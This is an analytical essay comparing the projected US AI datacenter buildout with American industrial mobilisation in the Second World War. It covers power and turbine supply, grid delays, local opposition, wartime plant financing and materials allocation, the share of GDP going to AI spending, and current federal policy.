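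Berg and Ho estimated the number of chips by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales, assuming that the US share of the world's AI computing would stay the same and that the project would take over most of it. The hardware would cost about $230 billion a year, which as a share of GDP is close to the Apollo program's peak spending. They assumed that money and political support would be available, but acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips and that buying on this scale could raise prices.

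Berg and Ho's power estimate depends heavily on chips becoming more efficient. They assumed, among other things, that energy efficiency improves by 40 percent every year. At the electricity use they give for an H100 server, 27 million actual H100s would need about 38 GW, five times their estimate. Aschenbrenner allowed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which would give 27 GW.

For electricity, they pointed to 8.8 GW of gas plants that developers already planned to install in 2027. The project could claim that equipment or take power from existing plants near large datacenter sites in Texas and Pennsylvania. They acknowledged that plants of more than 3 GW have usually taken about five years to complete, but expected government backing to shorten that considerably.

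Giving a project priority for turbines looks feasible at 7.4 GW, which is less than five months of GE Vernova's recent shipments. But 100 GW would take the company's entire output for five years. A priority order moves some buyers to the front of the line and makes everyone else wait longer, as the War Production Board's orders did in 1942. It works best when the favored project is small compared with the industry.

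### Grid connections, permits and neighbors

The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook projects that the world's datacenters will use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, twice as much as now. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan 2026) reports that the agency counts 93 large AI sites under construction, which together will need around 50 GW, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. The agency expects 120 GW of new datacenter capacity worldwide by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for AI. Aschenbrenner had projected that AI alone would use about 850 TWh in 2028 and more than 4,000 TWh in 2030. The agency's projection already allows for delays in supply, so it does not measure how much power AI companies would buy if they could get it.

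Waiting for a grid connection is one of the worst delays for new datacenters. A datacenter takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long. In several large markets, the announced datacenters would need more power than the whole local system supplies at its peak. Some of the delay comes from slow approvals and some from a shortage of equipment such as transformers. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer production capacity by 50 percent, but its target date is 2030.

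Companies have responded by generating power on site. Elon Musk's company xAI set up a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in four months by powering it with truck-mounted turbines and engines. SemiAnalysis estimates that xAI has over 500 MW of turbines near its datacenters. Meta has ordered ten gas plants for its 7.5 GW Hyperion site in Louisiana, according to the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Microsoft, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 are planning 5 GW in West Texas.

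These projects support Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI companies would turn to gas despite their climate pledges. They also weaken his claim that the barriers are "entirely self-made". Companies set aside their climate commitments, the first barrier on his list, without any new law, but then had to wait in a queue for turbines that regulators had not caused. He wrote that building enough turbines "wouldn't be trivial", but he treated it as a matter of capital spending and left the manufacturers' capacity out of his timetable.

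Other barriers fit his description better. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that companies prefer states like Texas that have plenty of gas and lighter rules, so the rules evidently matter to them. In July 2025 Anthropic, which needs large datacenters, asked the government to lease military and Energy Department land for them, speed up environmental reviews, and use federal powers to bypass slow state reviews of power lines. An executive order that month adopted similar ideas on federal land and environmental reviews. Such measures can save years on some projects, but most datacenters are on private land, where states regulate utilities and local governments control zoning.

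Local governments have become less willing to approve datacenters. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks the opposition, counted $64 billion of US datacenter projects that local resistance had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large datacenter proposal after residents objected to its use of water and power. In Memphis, residents and civil rights groups fought xAI's turbines because of the air pollution.

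People made these barriers and could in principle remove them, but residents would then have to accept burdens they can now refuse. The wartime government imposed such burdens. In 1943 the Army ordered about 1,500 people to leave their homes and farms to make room for Hanford, giving some only a few weeks. Berg and Ho mention forced moves as an option for a new national project. A private developer cannot force people to move, and even without any federal review it would still have to persuade a county board.

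## Money and control: who paid for the factories and who allocated materials

From 1940 to 1945, federal agencies paid roughly two-thirds of the about $25 billion spent on war plants and their equipment. Officials had first tried to get private companies to build the plants, but many were unwilling.

A company that built a bomber or shell factory in 1940 would have only one customer. The United States might stay out of the war, and if it fought, the orders would end with the war. Manufacturers had spent the 1930s with more factories than they could use, and civilian sales were finally recovering. According to Gropman, many preferred to supply the civilian market and feared ending up with excess capacity again. Politicians and union leaders accused them of a "strike of capital", but the fear was reasonable, since nobody expected to find peacetime buyers for 50,000 planes a year.

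### Paying for the plants

The government began with a tax break, which passed the Senate Finance Committee in July 1940 by 11 votes to 10. It let a company deduct the full cost of a new war plant from its taxable income over five years instead of about 20. If a plant cost $10 million and the company paid tax at 40 percent, the deduction would save it $200,000 a year over 20 years, or $800,000 a year over five. The total saving would be $4 million either way, so the company would still have to earn back the other $6 million from sales. Faster write-offs therefore helped companies that were confident of getting orders, but they could not make up for a lack of orders. They became more valuable as wartime taxes on excess profits rose.

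Most war contracts covered the company's production costs and added a fixed fee. The law capped the fee at 7 percent, but the usual fee was 5 percent, and the Army Air Forces generally paid 4. These cost-plus contracts let work begin before anyone knew what a new bomber would cost, though they gave contractors little reason to economize.

For many of the largest plants, the government took on nearly all the risk. In August 1940 it set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for factories, kept ownership of them and leased them to private companies, often for a token rent. The companies ran the plants and usually had an option to buy them later. The journal American Affairs reports that these investments accounted for 96 percent of the country's synthetic rubber production, 90 percent of its magnesium, 71 percent of its aircraft and aircraft engines, and 58 percent of its aluminum. By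 the end of the war the corporation owned 10 to 12 percent of American industrial capacity.

By September 1947 the government had sold about $2.1 billion of the $5.1 billion in industrial property it had put up for disposal, nearly all of it from the Defense Plant Corporation. Some plants sold for far less than they had cost. U.S. Steel paid about $47.5 million for a steelworks at Geneva, Utah, that had cost the government around $200 million. Reynolds and Kaiser took over government aluminum plants, which ended Alcoa's near-monopoly.

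Many communities gained from the plants even where the Treasury lost money on them. Garin and Rothbaum (2020), in *Was the Arsenal of Democracy an Engine of Mobility?*, compared counties that got large government-financed plants for reasons specific to the war with counties that had looked similar in 1930. In the counties with plants, manufacturing employment rose by 30 percent and production wages by 10 percent, and both were still higher in 2000.

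### Too many urgent orders

By 1942 Congress was providing money faster than industry could use it. The government had been allocating scarce materials through priority ratings, which determined the orders manufacturers filled first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how the ratings became less effective. An official who gave a contract less than the top rating, A-1, risked being blamed if it ran late. Contractors could also pass ratings on to their suppliers, and they passed on the highest ones. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, and later they added AA and AAA above it. But the ratings still did not limit how much steel could go to top-rated orders.

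Those orders added up to more than the country could make. Robert Nathan, an economist who chaired the War Production Board's Planning Committee, presented the problem at the committee's first meeting, on February 20, 1942. According to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), the country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942, out of a national income of $105 billion to $110 billion, and about $60 billion in 1943. The 1942 schedule had already reached $47 billion, and another count of what the services wanted came to $60 billion.

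Simon Kuznets, who led the committee's research staff, checked the targets against supplies of raw materials, machine tools and labor. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of the government's history of the war agencies, the Army cut its 1942 program by more than a third between February and the end of May. But the programs for 1943 totaled $115 billion on October 6, when Nathan told the board that the country could not produce that much.

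General Brehon Somervell, the Army's supply chief, replied that the economists' data were unreliable and that their report should be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". According to Jim Lacey's book on the dispute, reviewed in the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, the findings meant that the Allies could not invade western Europe until 1944. The economists won, and the services made further cuts.

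Unrealistically high production targets could reduce output. Contractors hired workers and ordered parts for weapons they could not finish on time, which left fewer workers and parts for everyone else. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for another 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

On November 2, 1942, the board announced a new system for steel, copper and aluminum, designed by the investment banker Ferdinand Eberstadt. It worked in five steps:

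1. Seven agencies, including the War Department and the Navy, estimated how much of each metal their programs needed.
2. The board compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount.
3. The agencies cut their programs to fit and divided the metal among their main contractors.
4. Contractors passed part of their share to suppliers, using numbered authorizations that worked like ration tickets.
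5. Mills filled the orders that came with tickets and reported their shipments to the board.

Unlike a priority rating, a ticket was good only for a set amount of metal. In one quarter the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, 27.5 percent more than the board expected the mills to make. The board allotted them 16.9 million tons, still about 10 percent more than the expected supply, possibly to keep pressure on the mills.

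Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with the large rise in production in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think output rose mainly because the new factories were finally ready. They point out that the plan became compulsory only that July, when munitions output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak. By then metal was no longer very scarce, and agencies were not handing out their full allotments. The dates support their view of the plan. However, the cuts to military programs came earlier, during 1942, and may be one reason the metal shortages had eased.

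### What civilians gave up

The last civilian car came off the line on February 10, 1942. Carmakers had been using 80 percent of the country's rubber and 13 percent of its copper. By May the War Production Board had stopped production of more than 400 other civilian goods made with iron and steel. In September the government decided to ration gasoline nationwide, and the following spring it began rationing shoes, meat and processed food. People were earning more and had less to buy, which put upward pressure on prices, and in October 1942 Congress gave Roosevelt the power to control prices and wages.

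Higgs (1992), in *Wartime Prosperity?*, argues that the usual output figures make the war years look much too prosperous. Official estimates put real gross national product in 1944 at 93 percent above its 1939 level. Higgs finds that real output excluding military spending was only 5 percent above its 1939 level and 12 percent below its 1941 level. He adds that unemployment fell largely because the armed forces took in almost 11 million more people.

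Kuznets argued that weapons should count as output because, in a war for survival, victory is at least as important a goal as people's individual welfare. Higgs regards weapons as a cost of protecting the economy, however necessary. His measure better reflects how people lived, but the official figures are more useful for judging how much a country can build in an emergency. New Politics puts the fall in non-war output between 1940 and 1944 at 9 percent. Gropman found that consumer spending still rose, which was possible because non-war output also includes things like new houses, which the country largely stopped building.

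### How large the AI buildout is

U.S. military spending was about 37 percent of GDP in fiscal 1944. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that American AI datacenters and their power supply will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, or 3.63 percent of GDP a year. He expects 183 GW of datacenter capacity to be finished by 2032. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and he cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026.

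| Spending | Approximate share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| War spending, fiscal 1944 | 37% |
| Capital spending by the five companies, 2026 | 2.5% |
| Projected AI buildout, average for 2025–32 | 3.6% a year |
| Three-quarters of Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion for 2030, compared with the 2026 economy | 19% |

Aschenbrenner's forecast of $500 billion in worldwide AI investment for 2026 was too low. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts datacenter spending for 2026 at almost $1 trillion. Some of that has nothing to do with AI, but the total is close to what he expected for 2027.

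Aschenbrenner's cost estimate for the largest cluster looks less accurate. Van Nieuwerburgh puts a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion, which fits Aschenbrenner's "tens of billions" for 2026. At that price, a 100 GW cluster would cost $4.1 trillion, while Aschenbrenner estimated just over $1 trillion. He assumed that chips would become much cheaper for the power they use, and his estimate requires the cost per gigawatt to fall by about three-quarters in four years.

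Spending near 3 percent of GDP has a peacetime precedent in British railway investment, which averaged about 4 percent a year in the 1840s. Van Nieuwerburgh finds, however, that 3.63 percent would exceed all the major American infrastructure booms, including railroads, electrification and highways.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If worldwide investment reached $8 trillion a year and the same share went to the United States, the American portion would be about $6 trillion. As a share of GDP, that would be half the wartime level. No peacetime investment boom has come near that, and the government needed heavy taxes, borrowing and rationing to exceed it during the war.

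### Would it starve the rest of the economy?

The investment writer Ben Hunt thinks even the present buildout could damage the economy the way a war does. In Epsilon Theory's *World War AI* (2025), he notes that the $4 trillion to $5 trillion planned for American datacenters over four years is about what the Second World War cost in today's money. He expects AI to take so much capital and electricity that consumers will struggle to borrow and the government will eventually ration power.

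The dollar comparison is misleading because the economy is much larger now. Hunt puts the total at about 15 percent of one year's GDP, but spread over four years that is a little under 4 percent a year, around a tenth of the wartime share. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, much of it from Asia. Buying it uses savings but few American workers or materials. Hunt cites a New York Fed survey showing a record rejection rate for credit applications as evidence that the squeeze has begun, but higher interest rates could explain that as easily as AI.

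He has a better case on electricity, but his estimate that American datacenters will use 1,250 TWh in 2030 is higher than the International Energy Agency's latest projection for datacenters worldwide. Some rationing is already happening through queues for turbines and grid connections. Still, AI can make power, electricians and memory chips more expensive for other buyers without depriving the economy as a whole of the resources it needs.

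### Who owns the risk now

Private companies now choose the projects, pay for them and own or lease the results. They accept risks that manufacturers refused in 1940, because they expect to sell AI services to millions of customers for many years. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the five companies' capital spending is set to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, so more of the money now comes from leases, joint ventures and private lenders. These arrangements can keep debt off a technology company's books, but someone still loses money if demand falls short.

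The assets also wear out much faster than most war plants did. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply about $28 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt. Companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Even on a six-year cycle at constant prices, replacing the equipment for 183 GW would cost about $850 billion a year, more than the five companies' total capital spending in 2026. The buildings and power equipment would last longer, but a government that took over a failed datacenter might get little for the chips.

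### What the government does now

Federal support for the AI buildout is modest compared with the 1940s, but one tax break is more generous. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately instead of over five years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing this benefit would cost a typical 100-megawatt datacenter $61 million over its life, while a one-year delay would cost about $550 million. Federal land may therefore help more than the tax break if it gets projects running sooner. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for AI datacenters.

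The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, mainly connects the Energy Department's laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research. His order compares it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission does not finance commercial datacenters or decide who gets scarce equipment.

The original Defense Production Act gave federal orders priority and also covered plant expansion and wage and price controls. The U.S. Army War College's *Defense Production Act 1950 2020* notes that Congress narrowed it even during the Korean War, and the wage and price powers lapsed in 1953. Trump used the act in March 2025 to support mining of critical minerals. The modern system has only two priority ratings, DO and DX, and defense officials reserve DX for a few programs. This guards against the kind of inflation in priority ratings that occurred in 1941, but only as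 long as officials keep the DX list short.

Federal loan guarantees would bring the government closer to its wartime role. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would welcome a federal "backstop" for datacenter financing. After strong criticism, she and chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not seeking guarantees for its datacenters. Hunt did not believe them and predicted that the industry would need hundreds of billions of dollars directly from the government. A guarantee would leave taxpayers with the losses from a failed project without a share of the profits from a successful one, whereas the Defense Plant Corporation owned the factories it paid for.

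In the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham proposes a more permanent body, a National AGI Consortium, where AGI means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. His models include the War Production Board and SEMATECH, a chip research consortium founded in 1987. Companies and the government would share the cost, and private members would hold most of the seats on the governing board. The consortium would coordinate permits, grid connections and shared research, but could not develop its own AGI products. Congress would have to renew it every five years.

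Such a body might well speed up permits and research. But SEMATECH spent only about $200 million a year, less than the five technology companies now spend in three hours. Pham's consortium would also have little of the War Production Board's power to halt civilian production or take materials from one company and give them to another. Business leaders were reluctant to use such power even in 1941. When a federal price official ordered cuts in car production that July, the industrialists at the Office of Production Management, the board's predecessor, resisted until Roosevelt stepped in. A consortium run by AI companies would face a similar conflict whenever two of its members wanted the same turbines.
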